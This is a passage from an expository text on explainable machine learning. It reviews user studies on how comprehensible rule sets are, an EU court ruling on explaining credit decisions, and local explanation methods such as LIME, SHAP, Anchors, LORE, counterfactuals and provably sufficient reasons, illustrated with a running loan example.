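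Averages like these cannot show whether a particular bank or court needs a black box. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce one to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In the *XNNTab* results, a lender with one of the easier data sets would lose very little by choosing a decision tree or logistic regression, but on the hardest one, the score with that choice would be almost a third lower than XGBoost's.

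## How many rules a person can use

Premise 3 is that people cannot use a very large rule set. Researchers who extract rules usually infer this from the length of the list and rarely test it on people. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) repeated Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. They defined one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

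Several experiments have measured such mistakes and the time people need. The main ones used between 2 and 20 rules, so any conclusion about lists of hundreds of rules is an extrapolation. Within that range, extra rules slow people down a little when they apply a list to one case, and have a larger effect when they have to understand the whole list.

### Applying the rules to one case

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and invented a setting in which nobody could have prior knowledge: recommending meals or medicines to aliens. In one experiment, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the participants did three tasks with the rules in front of them:

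- choose a recommendation that fits the rules
- check whether a given recommendation fits the rules
- decide whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The increase was similar in both settings but statistically significant in only one. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered much more. Questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions that asked people to choose a recommendation, and people got significantly more of them wrong.

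These results may understate the difficulty. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the researchers thought this made any effect of complexity show up in response times rather than accuracy. They also analysed only the 367 people who passed a set of practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but the findings still describe only people who could already use such rules.

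In an earlier experiment, Narayanan and colleagues used only the checking task (*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, 2018). The 100 participants were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated the same terms or introduced more new concepts, according to a review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Lage and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of repetition on response time.

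At one second per rule, a person would need about nine minutes to read the 553 rules in Lal and Mithal's pruned list for the income task, and about three and a half hours to read the exact list of 12,802. Doing this by hand for every applicant would be impractical, but a program can find the rule that applies almost instantly. Length alone is therefore a weak objection if the reader only wants to know what the rules imply for one case.

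In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested a wider range of tasks with decision trees that classify animals. The trees had 3 to 11 final branches, each equivalent to one rule. Of the 69 students and researchers who took part, 52 completed all the tasks.

| Task | What people had to do | Average time (seconds) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
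| Classify | Find the class of one animal | 17.8 | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 27.3 | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 15.9 | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find the property that makes some members of a class unusual | 25.9 | 72.8% |

Part of the extra time for the "explain" task came from the additional mouse clicks it required. In the "classify" task, the best predictor of response time was the answer's depth in the tree. Deeper answers took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. The total number of branches mattered less, because a reader who classifies one animal follows a single path and can ignore the rest. Piltaver and colleagues recommended putting the most common and most important cases near the top. Even a tree with many rules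 can then be quick to use for most cases.

### Why rule sets of the same size can differ

Format affects how easily people can use the same information. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared the three formats in a study of credit scoring. Business students with no experience of any of them classified applicants, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry, gave the best results, according to both Piltaver and colleagues and Lage and colleagues. *Interpreting Predictive Models* reports another comparison, in which people reasoned better about decision trees extracted from a model than about lists of rules.

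Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. On average, people preferred a tree with 4 branches to one with 10 by 1.92. They preferred a diagram to an indented text version of the same tree by 2.31, although they had already grown used to the diagrams during the survey. They also preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54, which is a problem for short rule lists whose conditions refer to numbered hidden units.

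In another experiment, Lage and colleagues measured how much new concepts slowed readers. They defined a concept, such as "windy", as a combination of facts about the alien, and used it in several rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines had added in the experiment on length. The comparison is imperfect because readers could skip most of the extra lines but needed every concept to find the answer. Even so, the result shows a drawback of the compact knowledge bases that replace thousands of plain rules with a chain of intermediate conclusions, since the reader may have to work through every step.

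People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when Lage and colleagues wrote out a concept's definition in each rule instead of naming it and defining it on a separate line. The rules were longer, but people did not have to look anything up. Names may still help when readers already know what they mean. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes applied rules faster when the rules used intermediate concepts they recognised.

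### Predicting the model without looking at the rules

A loan officer who works with a model every day may want to anticipate its outputs without consulting the rules each time. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this ability with 340 people and two small neural networks. One network judged the quality of wines and the other whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. Some participants saw a decision tree with at most four or eight rules, others a list of weights, and others a mixture of the two. All then predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for some cases and hidden for others. After each prediction, they learned the network's output.

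When people could see the rules, they predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When the rules were hidden, they predicted 63.9% correctly for both, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the rules perfectly would have scored 90%, because Rawshan and colleagues chose cases on which the explanations matched the network that often. Trees with up to eight rules were not significantly harder than trees with up to four. People struggled to remember even these short lists, so cutting a list from 100 rules to 20 is unlikely to let anyone predict a model from memory.

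Participants who saw weights did about as well when the explanation was hidden as when it was visible. For wine, they predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly from memory, significantly more than participants who had learned rules. For mushrooms, rules worked better than weights while the explanation was visible (78.7% versus 65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues thought this was partly because the mushroom features interact more, and a short list of weights cannot express those interactions.

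Both groups found it much harder to change an output. When Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change the network's answer by altering one feature of a wine, those who had rules succeeded in 26.8% of attempts and those who had weights in 43.6%. These figures exclude 300 people who failed the initial questions about how to read the explanations.

In other settings, longer explanations may make people less accurate at predicting a model's output. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that used a model of house prices, in which people did worse when the explanation was longer.

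*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of shortening explanations. Its 99 participants read why two specimens belonged to a category, such as slow-growing cacti, and then classified six new specimens without the explanation. They did this for flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Some explanations grouped values that led to the same result, for example by replacing "water" with "water or mud". Others left out details that could not affect the classification, and some did both.

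Grouping made people significantly more accurate. Leaving out details did not, but people who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw the full version. Each group of participants had only 15 to 44 people, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance. The grouped values had no new name, so the finding fits Lage and colleagues' result that people work faster when a rule spells out its concepts.

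### Finding faults and describing the whole model

A supervisor who asks whether a model ever approves people with missed payments has to look beyond the first rule that applies. Of the tasks Piltaver and colleagues tested, "discover" is the closest to this kind of search. It was also the hardest, even though no tree had more than 11 branches. Experts in data analysis answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%. The number of branches also mattered more than in the other tasks, because people had to scan the whole tree.

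Whether rules are ordered affects how easily people can describe a model. In the list that Rudin used to predict arrests, each rule after the first begins with "otherwise", so a reader of the third rule must remember that the first two did not apply. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) proposed sets of independent rules that readers can interpret separately. According to Lage and colleagues, people described the boundaries between a model's classes faster and more accurately with these sets than with ordered lists.

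Predicting a model's outputs and describing how it produces them are different tasks. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants had to predict how a model would classify time series and describe in their own words the pattern they thought it used. Someone might predict many outputs from a rough impression of the pattern, so a good score on new cases does not prove that they could explain the model to a regulator.

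A list of rules can also be too short to give a person an accurate understanding of a model. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete and how correct the explanations of a recommendation system were. Complete explanations were important for understanding the system accurately.

### Tools for exploring longer lists

Software can reduce how much people have to read at once. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) displays each rule as a row and each feature as a column. It also shows how many examples each rule covers and how often the rule matches the model. Users can hide rules that cover few examples or restrict the display to one group, such as patients over 50. Hiding rare rules resembles Lal and Mithal's pruning, except that users can bring the rules back.

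Ming and colleagues used the display to look for weaknesses in a neural network that predicts diabetes. They used a list of 22 rules to identify the patients the network classified with confidence and filtered them out, leaving 62 patients with no obvious signs either way. The network was right about only 56% of these, compared with 79% of all the training examples. When they gave such patients more weight in training, average accuracy on new patients rose from 72.4% to 75.5%.

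Ming and colleagues also tested the display on nine people, who each answered 12 questions about a list of 20 rules. When asked where the network was most likely to be wrong, participants gave 17 correct answers out of 18, but they only had to choose from four highlighted rules, not search the full list. The researchers wrote that users could explore over 100 rules without much effort, but they had only checked readability for lists of fewer than 60. They did not know whether people could form an overall picture of a model from a longer list.

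### When longer rules are more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguished a rule's comprehensibility from its plausibility, which is how likely a person is to accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but nobody would believe it. They collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four subject areas. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones.

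One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Extra conditions can make a rule sound more convincing even if they add nothing to its accuracy. Longer rules might therefore help persuade customers to accept a model's outputs, but they could be risky when customers need to notice its errors. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* notes that rule-based explanations often led people to rely on a model even when it was wrong. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of medical software in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the software too much.

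### Rule sets compared with explanations of single outputs

These experiments mostly compare one rule set with another, so they do not show whether people would do better without one. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite 2014 experiments by Martens and Provost as evidence that explanations of single outputs are preferable for models that classify documents. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations helped people judge predictions they could not easily check, such as whether someone would reoffend, but added work without improving performance when people could check the answer by reading a text.

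In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Some found a global feature-importance chart completely unhelpful for understanding a particular decision, while most found a chart for that single decision helpful to some degree. They disagreed most about rules for the single decision, rating them from "not at all helpful" to "very helpful". These ratings are opinions and don't show which explanation would have led to fewer mistakes.

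### A legal standard for concise explanations

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since ruled on how much a person must be told. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The judgment gives people in this position a right under the GDPR to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

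The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can contest the decision. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. For credit assessments, the Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, Rosa's bank could tell her that it would have approved her loan if she had owned her home or had no other loan.

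Even a faithful list of thousands of rules would almost certainly fail this test as an explanation for a customer. A short explanation can also fail if it does not match what the model did. The Austrian court had found signs that Dun & Bradstreet told the customer her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice held that the company would have to explain how it had reached the actual result.

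The form of explanation that the Court suggested may not be easy to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants who were shown what would have changed the result understood their explanations less well than participants who were shown which features mattered. Lage and colleagues' participants also made more mistakes on questions about changed facts, but they had to work out the answers themselves, which a bank can do for its customers.

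The judgment sets a standard for what the affected person receives, but regulators can ask for more. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A rule set that is too long for a customer could still be useful to an authority with the time and software to search it.

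## Explaining one output by testing changes to its input

A bank can find the kind of explanation the Court suggested without extracting rules. It can change one entry in Rosa's application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Martens and Provost (2014) developed an early method of this kind for text in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, because they thought global rules could not explain models with tens of thousands of features.

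### The case against global rules for documents

Their main example was a model that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. The data contained 25,706 pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A linear model, with one weight per word, classified 96.2% of new pages correctly.

Martens and Provost first tried to explain the model as a whole. A decision tree trained on the model's outputs had 327 nodes but matched only 87% of them, and pruning the tree lowered its fidelity further. They also tried listing the words with the largest weights, but needed more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages the model had flagged. The pages had too little in common, and the explanations for 100 of them used 810 different words.

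They also objected more generally that extracted rules leave some outputs unexplained and explain others less precisely than they could be explained. A manager who gets a complaint about one page usually wants to know about that page.

Their alternative was to find a set of words whose removal would change the model's answer. The set must be minimal, so removing only some of its words would not be enough. The search has three steps:

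1. Remove each word in turn and record the model's score.
2. Keep the removal that lowers the score most, and try removing each of the other words as well.
3. Continue until the answer changes.

For a page with 100 different words and a 15-word explanation, the search takes about 1,400 queries if it never has to backtrack. Trying every set of 15 words would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ queries. Martens and Provost proved that for linear models the search finds the shortest possible explanation.

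With a limit of 30 words, the method explained 84% of the flagged pages. The explanations averaged 15 words and took about three seconds each. For a nonlinear model they took almost three minutes, mainly because that model was slower. Short rule lists often fail to reproduce a model's mistakes, but this method worked especially well on pages that the linear model had flagged by mistake. It explained 90% of these, with nine words on average, compared with 76% of the correctly flagged pages.

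Martens and Provost wrote that their method was not meant for uses such as credit scoring. They noted that regulators often require a bank to be able to justify every decision its credit scoring model could make, sometimes before the bank starts using the model.

Garreau (2023) developed the idea further by proposing FRED, which finds a minimal set of words whose removal affects the output most and gives each word a score.

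### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation of any automated decision about them. Such an explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

A program can change each of Rosa's four features in turn, which is enough to find the two changes that would each get her approved: owning her home and having no other loan.

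Features such as income have too many possible values to try them all. Wachter and colleagues instead search for the altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered input *x*′, *y*′ is the desired score and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. The first part penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises large changes. The program increases λ until the model's score is close enough to the desired score.

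The result depends heavily on how *d* measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a simple squared distance, the search produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. They got more sensible results by dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the scaled changes. With this distance, the search changed only exam scores and, for black students, race.

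### LIME

A counterfactual shows one way to change the output, but not how much each feature matters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which estimates this by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input:

1. Create many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
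4. Find the weighted sum of a few features that best matches the model's outputs, with the closest copies counting most.

The loan model has only 16 possible applicants, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose an applicant's weight halves with each feature that differs from Rosa's, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The best formula then gives 0.44 each to owning a home and having no other loan, and 0.33 each to having a job and a clean payment record. The two larger values correctly correspond to the two features that led to Rosa's refusal. But the formula gives Rosa a score of 0.22 instead of 0, because no weighted sum of the features can exactly match "at least three of four".

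Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words for any one output. LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered to the output. A word-removal method similar to Martens and Provost's did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change the output.

LIME's explanations also showed that a model for distinguishing posts about Christianity from posts about atheism relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". The model was 94% accurate on posts from the same source as its training data, but only 57% accurate on other websites about the two subjects.

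### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to develop SHAP, a framework that covers LIME and five other methods. In SHAP, the features are the players, and a coalition is any set of them. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in coalition *S* have Rosa's values and the others vary.

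If all 16 applicants are equally likely, the average chance of approval is 31.25%. Learning that Rosa rents lowers it to 12.5%. Learning about her other loan then lowers it to 0, and her job and payment record make no further difference. If we instead learn her job and payment record first, the chance rises to 75%, then falls to 50% when we learn about the loan and to 0 when we learn that she rents. Renting lowers her chance by 18.75 percentage points in the first order and by 50 in the second.

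The Shapley value φ of feature *i* is its average effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every coalition *S* that does not include feature *i*. The number of features in *S* is |*S*|, and *n* is the total number of features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

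For Rosa, the job and the payment record each add 13.0 percentage points, while renting and the other loan each subtract 28.6. Together, these bring the chance from 31.25% to 0, apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing up the output has all three properties they wanted:

- The contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missing features get no credit.
- If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its share never falls.

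An exact calculation needs the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. The loan model has only 16 coalitions, but a model with 20 features has 1,048,576, and each value may be an average over many queries. The problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022).

In practice, programs estimate the values, for example by averaging over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that a weighted linear fit was much more accurate than this sampling for nonlinear models. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, is essentially LIME with weights that make the fit produce Shapley values. Faster versions exist for some kinds of models, such as collections of decision trees.

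### One rule for one output

The next two methods produce rules without translating the whole model. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy its conditions. Its precision is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the output the rule predicts.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule with a precision of at least 95% and the highest possible coverage. The search starts with no conditions and adds facts about the input. For Rosa, it would go as follows:

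| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 69% | 100% |
| If the applicant has a job, refuse | 50% | 50% |
| If the applicant rents, refuse | 87.5% | 50% |
| If the applicant rents and has another loan, refuse | 100% | 25% |

The last rule is the anchor. For larger models, the program estimates precision from random inputs that satisfy the rule. It keeps several promising rules at each step and uses most of its queries on the rules that are hardest to rank.

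*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which starts with copies of the input, then repeatedly mixes and randomly changes them, keeping those that stay close to the original. Half of the search is for inputs with the same output, and half is for inputs with the opposite output. LORE then trains a small decision tree on the results. The path the original input follows becomes the rule, and the paths to the opposite output that require the fewest changes to the input become counterfactual rules. For Rosa, LORE could return the same rule as Anchors, together with "if the applicant rents but has a job, no missed payment and no other loan, approve".

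Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single tree for the whole model. On data about defendants, the local trees matched the model's output for the person being explained 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the single tree. On credit data, the figures were 92.5% and 88.0%. The local trees were also shallower. In the remaining 6% to 8% of cases, LORE's rule explained an output that the model had not given.

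### The cost of each explanation

The following estimates are for a model with 20 features. The counterfactual search tries one alternative value for each feature, changing features one at a time and in pairs. The exact Shapley calculation queries the model once for each subset of features (coalition).

| Method | Queries for one output | Queries for 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 210 | 21 million |
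| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 500 million |
| LORE with 1,000 inputs and 10 rounds | about 10,000 | about 1 billion |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | about 20,000 | about 2 billion |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 105 billion |

Anchors has no fixed running time, because it keeps sampling until it reaches a required level of statistical confidence. Even if every sample agrees with a rule, it takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%, and Anchors has to compare many rules. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

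None of these computing requirements depends directly on how many rules it would take to describe the whole model. This is a major advantage over an exact translation, but not necessarily over a short approximation. TREPAN needs roughly 15,000 queries to build a tree of 15 tests, as many as LIME needs for three explanations. The tree can then provide a rule for any number of outputs without further queries, although its predictions will sometimes differ from the model's.

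Explaining single outputs therefore makes most sense when few people ask for an explanation or when the model runs quickly. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain an output of a forest with 1,000 trees, so 100,000 explanations would have taken about three and a half days. Explaining an output of an image network took about ten minutes, so 100,000 explanations would have taken almost two years. Several computers could share this work because each explanation is independent of the others.

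### Different answers for the same input

LIME, Anchors and LORE change the input at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each input and compared the features in the rules. A score of 1 means the rules always used the same features, and 0 means they had none in common. For neural networks, average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 for LORE and from 0.53 to 0.79 for Anchors, depending on the data. The lowest score for any model was 0.32, for Anchors on credit data. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) also found that explanations of the same output changed from run to run.

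A low score doesn't prove that any of the rules are wrong. If an applicant meets all four of the loan model's favourable conditions, any three are enough for approval, so there are four correct rules. Any two of these rules share only two of the four features, so they score 0.5. A bank could solve this problem by showing the applicant all four rules.

Taking more samples reduces random variation but requires more computation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Some of the variation comes from how the samples are weighted rather than from chance. If each changed feature divides an applicant's weight by ten instead of two, LIME's formula for Rosa gives 0.77 to the home and 0.15 to the job, instead of 0.44 and 0.33. If all 16 applicants count equally, every feature gets 0.375.

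Wachter and colleagues showed that the choice of neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. They fitted straight lines to a curve over wider and narrower ranges around the same point. Some lines rose and others fell, so a person would increase a value if they followed one explanation and reduce it if they followed another. The best remedy Ribeiro and colleagues offered was to measure how well LIME's formula matches the model on the sampled inputs and show users the result. This can reveal a poor fit, but it doesn't show which neighbourhood is relevant to a user's question.

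The artificial inputs can cause errors too. Bobek and Nalepa found that LORE's trees could contain "phantom branches", which apply only to generated inputs. Their method, LUX, relies more on real data, and they reported that its explanations were simpler and more consistent than those of LORE and Anchors.

### Disagreement between methods

Guidotti and colleagues gave an example in which LORE and Anchors explained the same credit decision differently. LORE's rule used loan size, the applicant's housing, other debtors and credit history, while the Anchors rule used credit history and loan length. Both rules could be correct, since different sets of facts can each be enough for the same output.

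Methods can also give conflicting results because they are designed for different questions. The counterfactual search shows that owning a home would be enough to get Rosa approved. Her Shapley values attribute only part of the refusal to the home and part to the loan, which might suggest that she has to deal with both. Martens and Provost similarly complained that methods that score every word don't show which combination of words led to the output.

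Lundberg and Lee addressed disagreement among scoring methods by using Shapley values, the only scores that have the three properties they specified. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, as Rosa's score of 0.22 illustrates. But even exact Shapley values depend on what the input is compared with. If we compare Rosa with an applicant who meets all four favourable conditions, instead of the average applicant, renting and her other loan each subtract 50 percentage points. Her job and payment record then contribute nothing, because that applicant has them too.

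This makes it important to specify the question and the comparison before choosing a method. Otherwise a bank could try several methods and show its customers whichever explanation looks best. The negative results noted in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) suggest that later research has not removed these concerns.

### Applying an explanation to the next input

An explanation that is correct for one input can be misleading about another. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader might conclude that "not" generally makes a text more positive, but in "not good" it has the opposite effect.

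They also measured this problem on nine combinations of models and data. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanation of one output to all other inputs predicted the model's outputs correctly between 66% and 81% of the time. Rules from Anchors were right between 93% and almost 100% of the time on the inputs they covered, and a user can tell whether a rule covers an input by checking the rule's conditions.

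However, the rules may apply to very few inputs. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average rule covered 1.1% of cases. Rules can also become very long when an input is close to the boundary between two outputs. One person's income prediction needed a rule with nine conditions, even though there were only 12 features. Choosing the rules carefully helps somewhat. For another model of repeat arrests, ten rules chosen this way covered about half of the cases.

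Counterfactuals can be equally incomplete. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, the explanations for black students showed that the network used race, but those for white students mentioned only exam scores. A white student could not conclude from such an explanation that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias, and recommended more general explanations for such purposes.

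A supervisor who wants to know whether a model ever approves people with missed payments has the same difficulty. One explanation may reveal such an approval, but even thousands cannot show that there are none. High precision doesn't guarantee that a rule has no exceptions either, because the samples used to estimate precision can miss rare ones.

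## Explaining one output with a proven sufficient reason

A solver can rule out such exceptions. This program searches for an input that satisfies a set of constraints, and it can also prove that no such input exists. A bank can use a solver to find a sufficient reason for an output, which is a set of features whose values alone fix the output and none of which can be dropped. Such a reason amounts to one rule, with a proof that the model has no exceptions to it. Rosa's sufficient reason gives the same rule that Anchors found: "if the applicant rents and has another loan, refuse".

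Without such a proof, a rule often has exceptions. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked the rules that Anchors found for three kinds of images. Only 25% of the rules for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small colour photographs guaranteed the network's output.

### The definition and the deletion algorithm

Let *M* be the model and *x* the input. A set of features *S* is a sufficient reason for the output *M*(*x*) if it meets two conditions:

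1. *M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every possible input *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on all the features in *S*.
2. No smaller set within *S* meets the first condition.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an "abductive explanation" this way. Without the second condition, the set of all features would always qualify.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied this idea to learned models. The usual way to find a reason is a deletion algorithm:

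1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, and ask the solver whether the output can now change.
3. If the output can change, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Do the same for each of the other features. Those still fixed at the end are the reason.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when at least three of its five inputs are on. In the input to be explained, A, B, C and D are on and E is off, so the answer is "yes". Going through the inputs in alphabetical order gives:

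| Input to free | Inputs still fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D on, E off | No, three are always on | Leave A free |
| B | C and D on, E off | Yes, if A and B are off | Keep B |
| C | B and D on, E off | Yes, if A and C are off | Keep C |
| D | B and C on, E off | Yes, if A and D are off | Keep D |
| E | B, C and D on | No, three are always on | Leave E free |

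The sufficient reason is that B, C and D are on. The algorithm kept B because the output could change with A and B free. Freeing more inputs later cannot remove that possibility, so the algorithm needs only one pass.

A different order can give a different reason. If the algorithm starts with D, it returns A, B and C. All four reasons for this output have three features, but in other models the lengths vary. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with three features in which the first feature alone is a sufficient reason, and the second and third together are another. If the algorithm starts with the first feature, it frees that feature and returns the longer reason.

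### How many reasons one output can have

An output can have many sufficient reasons even when each one is short. For example, the majority function of 21 inputs has 352,716 plain rules, and the input with all 21 features on satisfies every one of them. Each rule gives a sufficient reason with 11 features. The deletion algorithm finds one of these reasons with 21 checks, but listing them all would reproduce the full rule list.

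A single reason can then mislead, because it includes 11 inputs and omits 10 others that matter just as much. Which inputs it includes depends only on the order in which the algorithm tried them.

A sufficient reason may also be poor advice. Suppose an applicant has no job, rents, has missed a payment and has another loan. Any two of these facts guarantee refusal, so there are six sufficient reasons. The bank might say only "You rent and you have another loan." If the applicant then buys a home and pays off the loan, the model will still refuse, because the applicant has no job and has missed a payment. To change an output, a person has to invalidate every sufficient reason for it. A counterfactual explanation is better suited to that.

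*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes handling the potentially exponential number of reasons by keeping one representative from each group of reasons that apply to exactly the same possible inputs. This helps when features depend on each other. For example, if people pay mortgage interest exactly when they have a mortgage, two reasons that differ only in which of these facts they mention apply to the same people, so only one is kept. The method does not help with the 21-input majority function if every combination of inputs is possible, because each of the 352,716 reasons then applies to a different set of inputs.

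### How hard it is to find a reason

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares different kinds of models with yes/no features by how hard it is to answer questions about one output. The first column of results covers decision trees and a type of decision diagram in which no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Trees and diagrams | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
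|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer features guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

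The classes have the following meanings:

- **Polynomial time:** the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which usually makes it manageable.
- **NP-complete:** a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- **coNP-complete:** the same class as checking an extracted rule, where only counterexamples are sure to be quick to check.
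- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** one hard problem contains another. The computer has to search through many sets of features, and checking each set is itself coNP-complete. Most experts believe the search would stay hard even for a machine that solved every NP problem instantly.
- **#P-complete:** the task is to count all the solutions, which experts believe is harder still.

The deletion algorithm tries removing each feature in turn and checks whether the remaining ones still guarantee the output. Each check is fast for a decision tree, but for a network that classifies 784-pixel digit images, the algorithm means solving up to 784 instances of a coNP-complete problem. It still needs only one check per feature, whereas extracting an exact rule list may require finding and checking exponentially many rules.

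Finding the shortest reason is harder than finding one with no superfluous features, except when the model is a single unit. In that case, Barceló and colleagues rank the features by how strongly their current values support the output, then add them in that order until the chosen values guarantee the output. For Rosa, only renting and the other loan support refusal, so the method selects those two.

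The results for trees show that a model can be easy to read even when explaining its outputs is computationally hard. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, but finding the shortest reason is NP-complete for decision trees. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that their measure concerns worst cases, and they did not present it as the right definition of interpretability. They also proved, under standard assumptions, that finding the smallest change to an input can be harder for a network with 36 layers than for one with 6.

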